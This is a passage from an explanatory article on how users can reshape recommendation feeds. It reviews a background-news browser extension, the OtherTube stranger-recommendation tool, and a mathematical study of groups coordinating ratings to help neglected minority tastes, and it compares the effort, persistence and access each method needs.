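During the two middle weeks, news made up 7.7% of the control group's recommendations and 3.6% of its viewing. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Yu and colleagues estimate that the background videos led people to watch about one extra news video on each day they used YouTube. In the final week, the effect shrank to a quarter of a video a day. For most participants, that week included Christmas or New Year, which may have reduced their interest in news.

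The recommendations also became less one-sided. On a scale from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), the average slant of political and news videos recommended to very conservative participants fell from 0.35 to 0.24. The videos they watched also moved towards the centre, from 0.59 to 0.46, but remained more partisan than the recommendations. These are before-and-after figures, and the researchers advise caution about the last week because fewer people were active.

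The banner had no significant effect, and only 12.7% of the people who saw it clicked the news button. Participants had already agreed strongly that following the news was important (4.05 out of 5 on average), so they may not have needed persuading. Making news easier to come across worked better than recommending it as a good habit.

More news did not change people's political participation, polarisation, support for democratic norms or ability to judge whether claims were true, though two weeks may be too short for such effects. The group with the background videos used YouTube on 0.57 more days than the control group during those two weeks.

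Yu and colleagues also compared each day's recommendations and viewing with those of the day before. When the share of news in recommendations rose by one percentage point, its share of videos watched the next day rose by 0.16 points. A one-point rise in the share of news watched led to a rise of only 0.02 points in the next day's recommendations. The researchers conclude that the algorithm influences users more than users influence the algorithm. But one day is a tiny part of most people's viewing history, so watching differently for months could still have a large effect.

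The experiment is good evidence that a feed can change without sustained effort by its user. It is weaker evidence about overall variety, because the researchers measured news and political slant but not how many other subjects remained in the feed. People who are tired of cooking videos may not want news instead. The same technique could presumably add astronomy or jazz, but somebody would still have to choose what to add.

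### Borrowing a stranger's recommendations

Bhuiyan, Bautista Isaza and colleagues (2022) built OtherTube, a browser extension that placed a stranger's recommendations at the top of a user's YouTube homepage, next to an anonymous profile that could show the stranger's age group, gender and interests. Users could move on to another stranger or save one whose taste they liked. In exchange, they shared their own recommendations, after removing any they wanted to keep private.

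In the summer of 2021, 41 Americans used the tool for ten days. In daily surveys, 36 described finding new interests, and 11 rediscovered things they used to like. One new parent found a video about investing for a child's future. Although 37 people watched at least one video from a stranger's list, participants clicked on only 6% of the videos collected, and 25 said they had skipped some because the subjects didn't interest them. Four worried that watching an unfamiliar video would affect their own recommendations, though someone trying to retrain a feed would want that effect.

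OtherTube seems to have helped people discover things mainly by adding a second list of recommendations. Participants' answers about whether YouTube itself was recommending more diverse videos did not change significantly between their first and last days. They also moved on to another stranger about 4% less often each day, perhaps because the trial was small and they kept seeing the same profiles.

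Bhuiyan and colleagues had no control group, so some of these discoveries might have happened on ordinary YouTube. Only a small minority of the 318 eligible people invited chose to take part. One participant already had a simpler way to find new music, by opening a private browser window so that YouTube treated them as a new user.

### Acting together

One person's viewing can also affect what other people see, because recommenders use the behaviour of similar users. Haroon and colleagues suggest that if enough people ran a tool like CenterTube, recommendations might change even for those who had not installed it.

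For *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2026), Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata asked 100 people on Prolific, a site that pays research participants, whether they had tried to influence feeds. Sixty-eight said they had deliberately interacted with content to change their own recommendations. Thirty-two said they had interacted with or avoided content to change other people's, often to promote a creator they supported or limit the spread of harmful content. The survey shows that some people try this, but not whether it works or how common it is among the public.

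The paper's main result is mathematical and concerns a recommender that can't learn every user's taste in full, so it keeps only the strongest patterns in the ratings. If n people each rate the same item 1 and rate nothing else, the strength of that pattern (its singular value) is √n.

Suppose 100 people like only football and nine like only poetry, and the system ignores any pattern with a strength of 5 or less. Football has a strength of 10 and poetry has a strength of 3, so the poetry fans are offered football. Some football fans now decide to help by giving poetry a rating of 0.95:

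| Football fans who take part | Strength of the weaker pattern | Recommendation for poetry fans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | Football |
| 20 | 4.7 | Football |
| 35 | 5.1 | Poetry |
| 60 | 4.7 | Football |

With 20 helpers, the poetry pattern is still too weak. With 35, the poetry fans get poetry, and the football fans still get football because they rate it slightly higher. With 60, so many people appear to like both that the system no longer treats poetry as a separate taste.

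Fedorova and colleagues prove that such a group can improve recommendations for a neglected minority without making anyone else's worse, provided the group's size and ratings meet certain conditions. They also tested this by training a language model on Goodreads data to recommend books. When 80% of the readers who mostly liked bestsellers also boosted ten niche books, recommendations for the niche readers improved and overall accuracy barely changed. It would be hard to persuade that many real readers to take part.

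In the mathematical model, each person gets a single recommendation, so nobody's own feed becomes more varied. Poetry fans benefit because they no longer get the same recommendation as everyone else, which reduces homogenisation between users. The platform may benefit too, because the extra ratings count as engagement even when participants intend them as a protest.

### Effort, persistence and access

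| Method | Effort for the user | How long it lasts | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching different videos | Searching and hours of viewing | Audits stopped when the viewing did | An ordinary account |
| Background news (Yu and colleagues) | Installing an extension | At least a week, with a smaller effect on viewing | A desktop browser, and a platform that counts automatic views |
| Strangers' recommendations (Bhuiyan and colleagues) | Installing an extension and browsing profiles | Use declined over ten days | A desktop browser and other participants |
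| Acting together (Fedorova and colleagues) | Organising many people | Not tested on a real platform | A recommender that learns from similar users |

The browser tools did not need YouTube's cooperation, but YouTube could break them by redesigning its pages or ignoring views from hidden tabs. Its terms also restrict automated access. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube could consider background viewing fraudulent but argue, citing US court rulings, that it would not be a crime. They also expect people with the most one-sided feeds to be the least likely to install such a tool.

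These extensions change or control pages in a desktop browser, so they can't work inside the YouTube or TikTok phone apps. The OtherTube trial excluded people who used YouTube only on their phones. A panel like OtherTube's doesn't appear in the app, but videos played in the background add to a history that YouTube can store with the person's account, so their effects could carry over to the phone. People who use only the apps can still search for new subjects and watch videos about them.
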